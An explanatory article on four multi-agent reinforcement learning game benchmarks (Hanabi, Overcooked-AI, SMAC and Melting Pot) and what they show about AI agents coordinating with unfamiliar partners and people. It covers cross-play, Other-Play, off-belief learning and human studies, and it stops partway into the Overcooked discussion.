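# What Hanabi, Overcooked, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and Melting Pot taught about AI coordination, and what they could not test

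## What are these game environments, and what do they ask of agents?

Hanabi, Overcooked-AI, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and Melting Pot are game environments, released between 2019 and 2022, in which researchers train and test groups of AI agents. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Overcooked-AI puts two cooks in a cramped kitchen, SMAC stages small battles from the video game StarCraft II, and Melting Pot is a large collection of simulated social situations. Each has fixed rules and a score so that research groups can compare methods, though researchers who later audited the environments questioned what several of those scores measure. Teammates all receive the same reward in the first three environments, but agents in most of Melting Pot do not.

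### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Training changes the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one play of the game from start to finish). Some methods estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and pick the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly to raise the return.

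Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in an environment where each agent's result depends on the others. This complicates learning because an action that worked earlier may stop working once a partner's policy changes. According to Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the most common arrangement is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm can use any information, including the full state of the game and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent has to act on its own observations alone.

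The reward structure determines what kind of problem the agents face. Several of Melting Pot's worlds are built around a small payoff matrix. Two matrices from the appendix of *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) show how these problems differ. The first, cut here from three colours to two, is a shared-reward game. Each cell gives the row player's reward and then the column player's.

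| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Blue** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two numbers in each cell are equal, so the only difficulty is choosing the same colour. The second matrix is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

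A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both defect, they score 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have scored by cooperating.

### The formal model of a team

Most theory about shared-reward teams uses the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a team whose members each see only part of the situation. Amato writes it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, with these parts:

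- I is the set of agents, and S the set of states. A state is a complete description of the situation; in Hanabi it would include every hand and the order of the deck.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action a.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
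- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i might receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations.
- H is the number of steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Agent i acts based only on its history hᵢ, which consists of its own past actions and observations, and never sees the state itself. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. The agents' policies together form a joint policy π, and the team's goal is to maximise the expected return, J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

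This problem is hard even in theory. By Amato's formula, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 128 deterministic policies over three steps and about two billion over five, and the team has to find the best combination of policies across its agents. In the worst case, the computation needed for an exact solution grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential. The problem becomes much easier if every agent can see the full state.

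Removing the observation parts of the model gives a multi-agent Markov decision process, which is the form used for the Overcooked-AI kitchen. Melting Pot keeps those parts, but its reward function takes the player's number as an extra input, R(s, a, i), so that each player collects its own reward. Leibo and colleagues call the result a partially observable general-sum Markov game.

### Familiar partners and strangers

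Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, or with the partners it trained alongside. It produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. It suits such games because when two players compete and one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's mistake can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects a reward of 3, but its human opponent blunders and it gets 7. In the shared-reward game, the agent expects a reward of 8 because it assumes its human partner will choose the best branch, but the human chooses the other branch and both get 1.

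A shared-reward game can also have several equally good solutions that work only if all the agents follow the same one. Philosophers call the settled choice among such solutions a convention, and the standard account is still David Lewis's from 1969. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes a convention as a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group and that could have been otherwise. Some groups greet each other with a handshake, others with a bow or a kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if everyone in the group does it.

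Agents in self-play pick up conventions of this sort without anyone intending it. To find out how much an agent depends on them, researchers use cross-play: they take agents from separate training runs and test them together. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, define the cross-play score of two joint policies π and ρ, for two players, as

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)].

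In cross-play, player 1 of the first team plays with player 2 of the second, then player 2 of the first plays with player 1 of the second, and the score is the average. One illustration is two chess players greeting each other before a game, with a reward of +1 if their gestures match and −1 if they do not. A team that always shakes hands scores 1 in self-play, as does a team that always bumps fists, but the two teams score −1 in cross-play. The same thing can happen in Hanabi if one team uses a hint of "blue" to mean "play this card" and another uses "red".

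Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner never met in training, without practicing together first. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several firms building self-driving cars that will have to deal with each other in traffic. The researchers ask which learning method the firms should choose if they can agree in advance on the method but not on the policies it produces.

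In their lever game, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and earn a perfect 1 in training. Strangers have no way to agree on which of the nine to pull, so if both choose among them, they match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. The sensible choice for strangers is the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that both can single out.

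Ad-hoc teamwork, an older and closely related problem, asks an agent to join whatever team it is given, good or bad, often with some chance to learn how that team plays. It can call for different behaviour from zero-shot coordination. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent trained to join self-play teams in the lever game would choose at random among the nine levers, since its teammates will choose from those. They also argue for a stricter reading of "zero-shot", under which designers may share high-level ideas about a learning method but no code, parameters or random seeds. Otherwise, designers could build an arbitrary convention into the shared method.

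### Hanabi

In February 2019, Bard, Foerster and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain published *The Hanabi Challenge*, which proposed the card game as a test for AI. Hanabi was already popular and had won the Spiel des Jahres award in 2013. The researchers added an open-source program to run the game and a protocol for reporting results.

Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards. In every colour there are three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold four or five cards, facing outwards, so that each sees the others' hands and not their own. On a turn a player does one of three things:

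- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it, for example "your first and third cards are red". This costs one of the group's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which wins back a token.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the group's three lives.

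The score is one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. A group that loses all three lives scores 0.

Bard and colleagues work out that a group can give at most 27 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore infer more from which hint a teammate chooses to give. If a teammate points out a single red card, for example, that card is probably playable.

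The "finesse" takes this further. Suppose player 0 tells player 2 about a 2, and the card is the red 2, which no one can play yet because the red stack is empty. Player 2 will probably mistake it for the white 2, which is playable, and try to play it. Player 1, whose turn comes in between, can see the red 2 and infers that the hint makes sense only if player 1 holds the red 1. Player 1 plays the red 1, player 2 can then play the red 2, and the group has placed two cards using one token.

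Bard and colleagues chose Hanabi for this kind of reasoning, which psychologists call theory of mind, the practice of explaining and predicting others' actions from their beliefs and intentions. They set two challenges: reaching a high score in self-play, and playing with unfamiliar teammates from a held-out pool after watching ten games those teammates played among themselves. Neither challenge tests memory, because by default the program tracks past hints for the agent.

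### Overcooked-AI

Later in 2019, Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley and Princeton built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to test the hypothesis that agents trained to play well with other AI agents would do much worse with people. They wanted a game in which coordination was difficult and learning algorithms were known to work, and they found no existing environment designed with both in mind.

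In Overcooked, two cooks move around a grid. At each time step, a cook can go up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while it cooks, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20, whoever did the work. The cooks repeat this for 400 time steps, and Carroll and colleagues count the total reward. The current release, described on PyPI's *Overcooked-AI* page, allows soups with up to three ingredients.

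Most of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from its five kitchen layouts. In *Cramped Room*, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In *Coordination Ring*, they have to travel around a loop without blocking it. *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a side of the kitchen that suits one part of the job. In *Forced Coordination*, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In *Counter Circuit*, passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them around it, though this is not obvious at first.

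Each cook in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, but it doesn't know what its partner is about to do and has no way to ask. At test time the partner is either a real person or a "proxy human", a model that Carroll and colleagues trained to imitate recordings of people playing.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

SMAC also dates from 2019, when Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, mostly from the University of Oxford, introduced it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. They complained that papers on cooperative MARL tended to use one-off toy problems, sometimes tuned to the method being proposed, so no one could tell how much progress the field had made. They wanted a common benchmark, like the collection of Atari games that researchers used for single agents.

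They also gave two reasons for keeping to cooperative problems. One was practical use, since a single operator of a distributed system, such as a traffic network, can state one goal for all of it. The other was that cooperative games are easier to evaluate, because testing agents whose interests differ requires choosing which opponents to test against.

SMAC starts with two small armies facing each other and leaves out the economy and army building of a full StarCraft II game. A separate agent controls each allied unit, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy with a hand-written script. There are 14 scenarios, with allied teams of 2 to 27 units. Some scenarios are even fights, while in others the allies are outnumbered. In one, 6 Zealots (close-combat soldiers) have to hold a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings.

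At each step a unit can move in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy or stop; medical units heal teammates instead of attacking. A unit sees what lies within a radius of 9 but can shoot only within a radius of 6, so it has to advance before it can fire. It also sees the last actions of teammates in view, but it can't distinguish teammates outside its sight radius from dead ones. The designers switched off the units' automatic return fire, so agents have to learn to shoot back. Typical skills are focusing fire on one enemy at a time, without doing more damage than is needed to kill it, and "kiting", which means retreating just fast enough that pursuing enemies can't hit the unit.

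The team shares one reward, made up of the damage it does, the enemies it kills and a bonus for victory. Researchers report the win rate and count a battle that runs out of time as a defeat. During training, the algorithm may use the full state of the map. During testing, each agent has only its own view and plays with the teammates it trained with.

### Melting Pot

Leibo and colleagues, at DeepMind and Google Brain, designed Melting Pot around the question of whom to test agents against. Researchers in other parts of machine learning test a system on data it has never seen. Doing this in MARL takes a lot of work, because each new test might mean writing a new game. But an agent's partners are part of its environment, so a new set of partners makes a new test. Leibo and colleagues sum this up as "substrate + background population = scenario". A substrate is a game world with its map, objects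 and rules. The background population is the set of agents that the designers prepared in advance. The agents being tested form the focal population.

Researchers may train focal agents in the substrate for any length of time and by any method, but the agents first meet the background population at the test. A scenario is in "resident" mode if focal agents are the majority and "visitor" mode if they are the minority. Visitor scenarios often test whether a newcomer can pick up the conventions and norms of its hosts (a norm is a rule that a group upholds by approval or punishment). A third mode fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everybody behaved that way. The main score is the average return of the focal players. It excludes the background players' returns, although Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring those separately to see whether the focal agents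 do harm.

*Clean Up* is a good example of a substrate. Seven players each get a reward of 1 for every apple they collect from an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river, and the dirtier the river, the slower the apples grow, until they stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but has to leave the orchard to do it and earns nothing for it. Players can also "zap" one another, which removes the target from the game for 50 steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each player sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, mostly in front of it.

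The right behaviour depends on what the strangers do. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes nine scenarios for *Clean Up*. In one, three focal players join four altruists who clean constantly, so the focal players do best by eating. In another, four focal players have to keep the river clean while three strangers only eat. In a third, the single stranger helps to clean whenever at least two others are cleaning, so at least two of the focal players have to start first.

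The original Melting Pot suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and the second version has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. The games range from pure competition to pure common interest and include all five Overcooked-AI kitchens, but most scenarios have mixed incentives. The suite has no language, and Leibo and colleagues name communication as the largest area of research they left out. Agapiou and colleagues added a broader aim for the second version. They wanted people working on AI's basic capabilities to encounter questions about its social consequences while the systems are still in the laboratory.

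### The designs compared

| | Hanabi | Overcooked-AI | SMAC | Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Players** | 2 to 5 | 2 | 2 to 27 allied units, against a scripted army | 2 to 16 in the first version |
| **Who gets which reward** | One score for the team | 20 to both cooks for each soup | One team reward for damage, kills and victory | Each player its own; in some substrates these coincide |
| **What is hidden** | One's own cards and the order of the deck | Only the partner's intentions | Everything beyond a radius of 9 | In most substrates, everything outside an 11 × 11 window |
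| **How agents can communicate** | Hints, which cost tokens, and the choice of any action | Movement and handling of objects | Visible actions only | Visible actions only, including zapping |
| **Partners at test time** | Training partners, or unfamiliar agents from a held-out pool | A model of human play, or real people | Training partners | Prepared strangers, usually alongside other focal agents |
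| **What is scored** | Points, from 0 to 25 | Total reward over 400 steps | Share of battles won | Average return of the focal players |

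## What did Hanabi teach about working with an unfamiliar partner?

By the end of 2019, agents trained in self-play averaged 24 points out of 25 in two-player Hanabi. A few months later, researchers paired agents from separate training runs of the same method, and the average fell to 2.52. Each run had produced its own code, which agents from other runs could not read. Most later work on the game tries to close the gap between those two scores.

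### High scores with familiar partners

Bard and colleagues tested three learning agents when they proposed Hanabi as an AI benchmark in February 2019. The best with two players, the Bayesian Action Decoder, averaged 23.92 points and scored a perfect 25 in 58.6% of its games. Learning agents did worse in larger groups, and one trained on more than 20 billion turns averaged only 16.80 with five players.

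Hand-written programs did far better there. One of them averaged 24.89 with five players and won 91.5% of its games outright. It uses a "hat" strategy, borrowed from a family of logic puzzles. In the simplest version, the player giving a hint works out a recommended move for every teammate, gives each recommendation a number and uses the sum to choose the hint. Each teammate can see everyone else's cards, so they can work out the other recommendations and subtract them from the total to find their own. A hint of "blue" is then mostly a code word, and a player who doesn't know the code will misread it.

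*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, December 2019) brought learning agents close to this level. A learning agent has to try random moves to find good ones, but in Hanabi every move also carries a message, and random moves make the messages unreliable. During training, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) shows each agent's teammates both the action the agent takes, which may be random, and the action it currently rates highest. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the two actions are the same and no extra information has to pass between them. The best agents averaged 24.08 with two players and 23.01 with five.

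All of these are self-play scores. SAD made it easier for teammates to interpret each other's moves, but its training did not favour meanings that an unfamiliar partner could guess.

### Private conventions

In an early test, Bard and colleagues paired ten of their independently trained agents with one another. Each agent scored 20 or more in two-player self-play, but scores dropped sharply in the new pairings, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner but themselves. One agent used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play.

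By contrast, separate runs of a simpler agent called Rainbow all learned nearly the same strategy. They hinted at ranks, usually to show that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspected that this was partly because Rainbow remembers only the last action, which leaves it few strategies to choose from. Rainbow also scored lower in two-player self-play, at 20.64.

Hu and colleagues measured the problem for SAD in March 2020 by training 12 agents, with three random seeds for each of four slightly different network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner interpreted the hint as "play your second card".

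The result also depends on how different the partners are. Hu and colleagues highlighted a published self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and still scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. It did much worse with people, as described below.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, changes what the agents try to maximise. Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the policy with the highest average return when someone has relabelled the partner's half of it at random:

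maximise E over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ renames states, actions and observations in a way that leaves the rules and rewards exactly as they were. Training goes as follows:

1. The researchers list the symmetries. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of swapping the five colours around, since no rule treats red differently from blue.
2. At the start of each game, every player gets its own random relabelling. A card that one player sees as red may look green to the other.
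3. The agents play and learn as usual, without knowing which relabelling their partner has.

A convention such as "red means play your second card" fails when the colours change, because the partner may see the hint as green. The agents can benefit only from conventions that still work after the change.

The lever game from the previous section, in which nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9, shows why Other-Play picks the right answer. The nine levers are symmetric, so a random relabelling is equally likely to send the partner to any of them. A policy of pulling the third lever, for example, earns only 1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11 during training, just as it would with a stranger. Relabelling can't move the 0.9 lever, because that would change the rewards, so pulling it earns the full 0.9. Mixing the two doesn't help, because an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p earns 0.9p²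 + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1.

Hu and colleagues prove that if all designers can agree on is a learning method, and actions come without shared names, both using Other-Play gives the best stable outcome. The results in two-player Hanabi were less clear-cut:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
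| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task required agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. Hu and Foerster had designed it for Hanabi, and it has nothing to do with symmetry. Yet on its own it raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards.

Other-Play also doesn't remove some private conventions. One of the agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't affect this rule, so Other-Play doesn't discourage it, and another training run could just as well produce an agent that uses the hint for a different card.

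In 2021, Treutlein and colleagues formalised this weakness, showing that several incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score and that the method has no consistent way to choose among them. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result was optimal for the problem as they had formalised it. But zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that this formal problem was the wrong one to solve.

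### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to control conventions without a list of symmetries. They distinguished between what a hint directly reveals and what a player infers from it. If a partner points out a green card, the card is certainly green, which they called grounded information. If the two players have agreed to point out only playable cards, the card is also playable, but that inference depends on the partner following the agreement.

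In off-belief learning, an agent treats the past and the future differently. It interprets everything that has happened so far as if all players had followed a fixed policy π₀, usually one that picks moves at random. It expects everyone to follow the policy it is now learning, π₁, from this point on. The value of having seen history hᵢ is then

V(hᵢ) = E[V₁(h)], with h drawn from B₀(hᵢ).

B₀(hᵢ) gives the probability of each complete history h, including the hidden cards, assuming the players had been following π₀. V₁(h) is the expected return from h if they all follow π₁ from then on.

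A small game shows how this affects arbitrary signals. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light at no penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess which animal it is or decline to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and declining earns 0.5.

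Self-play agents use the light. In some runs it means "dog" and in others "cat", so partners from different runs score +10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. With off-belief learning, Bob has to interpret the light as if Alice had chosen at random:

P(dog | light) = ½ P(light | dog) / [½ P(light | dog) + ½ P(light | cat)] = ½,

because a random Alice switches it on equally often for either animal. The light tells Bob nothing, so Alice gains nothing by using it, and the code never gets started. Removing the barrier still works, because Bob sees the animal whatever Alice's reasons were. Alice expects Bob to make good use of what he sees, so she pays the 5 and the team earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner trained this way.

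The different treatment of the future is essential. Hu and colleagues compared their method with an older approach, cognitive hierarchies, in which the first-level agent expects its partner to keep playing at random. As a first-level agent, Alice has no reason to give up points for information she expects Bob to waste, so she ends the game and takes 1.

Hu and colleagues also prove that a given π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, once the amount of randomness in the agent's choices is fixed. Separate training runs should therefore end up with the same policy. Researchers can then repeat the process, using the level 1 policy as the new π₀ to train level 2, and so on. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner's earlier hints were attempts to share useful facts, and can draw conclusions from that. These are the average scores in two-player Hanabi:

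| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a model of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

(The SAD agents used different networks, so that row is only roughly comparable.)

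At level 1, two players can average about 21 points with no conventions, which is probably the most informative result in the table. In more than 60% of its plays, the level 1 agent had enough information to identify both the colour and the rank of the card. Conventions add about three points at the higher levels, but because the SAD agents relied on private ones, their scores fell by more than 21 points when they played with strangers.

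Higher levels bring conventions back, but in a predictable order. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports that a measured convention gap rose with each level, from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5.

The proof that the method has a single solution covers only games in which players take turns. A game with simultaneous moves has to be converted into a turn-based one first, and the order chosen for the players can change the result. Hu and colleagues also note that people adapt to each other and develop new conventions during a game, which their agents don't do.

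### Playing with people

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on the website Hanab.live averaged 17 points, and that the best average for a rule-based agent playing with people was 15.

Hu and colleagues ran a small test of Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in alternating order. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The score was higher with Other-Play on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

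That is a large improvement, but only to about the level of the rule-based agent. The averages are also higher than they would be under the official rules, which give a score of 0 to any team that loses all three lives. Hu and colleagues let those teams keep their points. Teams lost all three lives in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with self-play.

A test by researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory was more discouraging. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), people played one series of games with a rule-based agent and another with a learned agent, which was trained using a method meant for playing with strangers. Participants didn't know which agent was which. There was no statistical difference in the scores, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is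 smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

Nearly everyone working on Hanabi was reporting only scores, but two agents can earn the same average while one of them leaves its partner guessing about every move. Siu and colleagues argued that researchers should measure people's opinions of a teammate as well as the team's results. Some have since done so. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent to help develop questionnaires about cooperation.

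Another approach looks for measurements that predict which teammates people will prefer. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), researchers collected a broad range of public Hanabi agents, had every pair play together and calculated a set of measures for each agent. They then tested some of the agents with people, including agents trained with three levels of off-belief learning.

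Agents that learn from records of human play can score higher than expert humans when playing with strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two such agents with people who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The agents and experts used random usernames and played with a varied group of unfamiliar partners. The agents also added pauses so that their speed wouldn't reveal what they were. Both agents outscored the experts. The comparison may have been unfair to the experts, since advanced players rarely choose the basic two-player game and mostly play with people they know. It was also difficult to collect enough games between people.

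### A standard test with artificial humans

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on Hanab.live. They first trained agents to imitate the recorded moves, but the three-player agents lost all their lives in about 71% of games. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the human moves, cut that rate to 0.27%.

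Research groups can see only 3,079 of the games. To take the test, they register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games against the stand-ins, which stay on Dizdarević and colleagues' servers so that no one can train against them. These are the average scores of some of the first entries:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| The human stand-ins themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |
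| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitation of the released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Training with a varied population of agents | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told them | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation of the released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

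Off-belief learning ranked first in two-player games, although it uses no human data. The methods that did use the released games gained less from them than Dizdarević and colleagues had hoped. Other-Play's median score was 19, far above its average of 13.91, which suggests that most games went fairly well but some went very badly.

It's less certain how far these scores apply to people in general. Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the stand-ins predict human moves and give hints about as often as people do, but they had not yet tested them alongside real players. Every game in their data also follows the "H-Group" conventions, a collection of strategies that players on the site learn and combine. The two-player games they released average 23.37, well above the 17 reported for pairs on the same site, though the samples differ, so conventions may not account for the whole gap. Strong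 human players seem to depend on conventions too, but theirs are public, so a newcomer can learn them before playing.

### Generalist agents and language models

Most Hanabi agents can play only with the number of players they trained for. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by describing the game in text. Its agent, R3D2, reads a description of the table and compares it with a short phrase for each possible move, such as "reveal blue 2". An extra player adds a few lines of text and a few possible moves, so one agent can learn the game for two to five players at once.

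R3D2 trains by ordinary self-play, with no method for coordinating with strangers, but its two-player cross-play scores were about as high as its self-play scores. It also did better than ordinary self-play agents when paired with off-belief learning agents. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that the text handles the colour symmetry, because two situations that differ only in colour have almost the same description. A version that read text but chose from a fixed list of numbered moves did worse in cross-play, so how the agent represents moves also matters. They tested only three training runs per method, but the result suggests that some of the failures blamed on self-play came from how earlier programs encoded the game.

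General-purpose language models began much lower, with GPT-4 rarely scoring more than 3 or 4 in Sudhakar and colleagues' test, but they improved quickly. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, each playing with copies of itself. Models trained to reason step by step generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. The best reached about 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what newer ones can do.

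Part of the difficulty was keeping track of the game. In one setting, each model received a description of what every player could deduce from past hints. In another, the models had to work this out themselves and write notes for their next turn. OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower in the second setting, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested cross-play by putting one copy of Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 with itself, into teams of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, without the collapse seen with SAD. They call this result preliminary because it involved only one pair of models. It may also reflect a lack of private conventions to lose rather than good coordination, since even the best language models scored below the 20.92 that level 1 off-belief agents reach without any conventions.

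Scores from different studies of language models need to be compared with care. Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all three lives, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in the two-player game with a copy of itself. Dizdarević and colleagues scored a game as 0 if the team lost all three lives, and they paired the same model with stand-ins for human players. It averaged 5.43, with a median of 0, and played only 100 games instead of 1,000.

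### Were the methods fitted to one game?

A sceptic could say that researchers mostly learned how to play Hanabi. Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, and Hanabi's colours provide an obvious one. The prediction task that helped Other-Play so much is about playable cards. Off-belief learning works most naturally when players take turns and an agent needs to guess only its own hand. Much of the evidence also comes from the two-player game, although Hu and colleagues did test three players. In that test, level 4 off-belief agents scored 23.02 in cross-play and Other-Play agents scored 17.36.

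A method's success in one of these games is weak evidence about how it will do in another. Training with a varied population of agents was first proposed for Overcooked, but in Hanabi it scored only 14.01 with the human stand-ins.

Cross-play has been used more widely outside Hanabi than any particular solution. It requires only two training runs and a score, and nothing about it is specific to cards. Ramesh and colleagues used it for language models, and Muglich and colleagues define it for shared-reward games in general. Off-belief learning has also had some use outside Hanabi. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to agents that have to discover a communication channel before they can use it.

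Some evidence also suggests that training on Hanabi helps with other tasks. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model on ratings of Hanabi moves, then tested it on a guessing game in which ten players who can't communicate try to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. Its success rate rose from about 61% to 72%. It also got better at answering questions about long sequences of events, while its mathematics scores barely changed. This was one small model, but the gains suggest that it learned more than tricks specific to Hanabi.

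A high cross-play score does not guarantee success with people. The self-play agent that scored 20.99 with partners from other runs of the same method averaged 9.15 with members of the board game club. Other-Play agents scored around 22 in cross-play but 13.91 with the human stand-ins, while the score for off-belief learning dropped much less, from 23.76 to 21.04. A low cross-play score is a good reason to expect trouble with strangers, but a high one may only mean that the partners were too much alike, since agents trained by the same method can share habits that no person has. Bard and colleagues originally proposed a more demanding test, with a varied pool of partners and ten sample games to learn from, but most work on Hanabi has used cross-play instead.

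## Does Overcooked test coordination with people?

In Hanabi, agents that did well with other programs often did worse with people. Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI to study that problem, and it has become one of the most common environments for testing AI agents with human partners. Their experiment suggested that agents need to learn from human play, but later researchers got better results without human data. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argued that the original kitchens mostly test something other than coordination.

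### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded between 12 and 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split them into two halves. They used one half to train a model that imitates human moves and the other half to train the proxy human for the tests. They then compared self-play agents with two other kinds of agent:

- Population agents trained in groups of three, and the training process regularly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the strongest.
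- Human-aware agents trained with the model of human play as their partner.

The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. They scored far worse with the proxy human, struggling to match even an agent that simply imitated human moves. The human-aware agents did much better with it.

Many of the failures were mundane. In *Asymmetric Advantages*, self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting beside it while their partner filled the bottom one. In *Coordination Ring*, they usually moved as if everyone would travel in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

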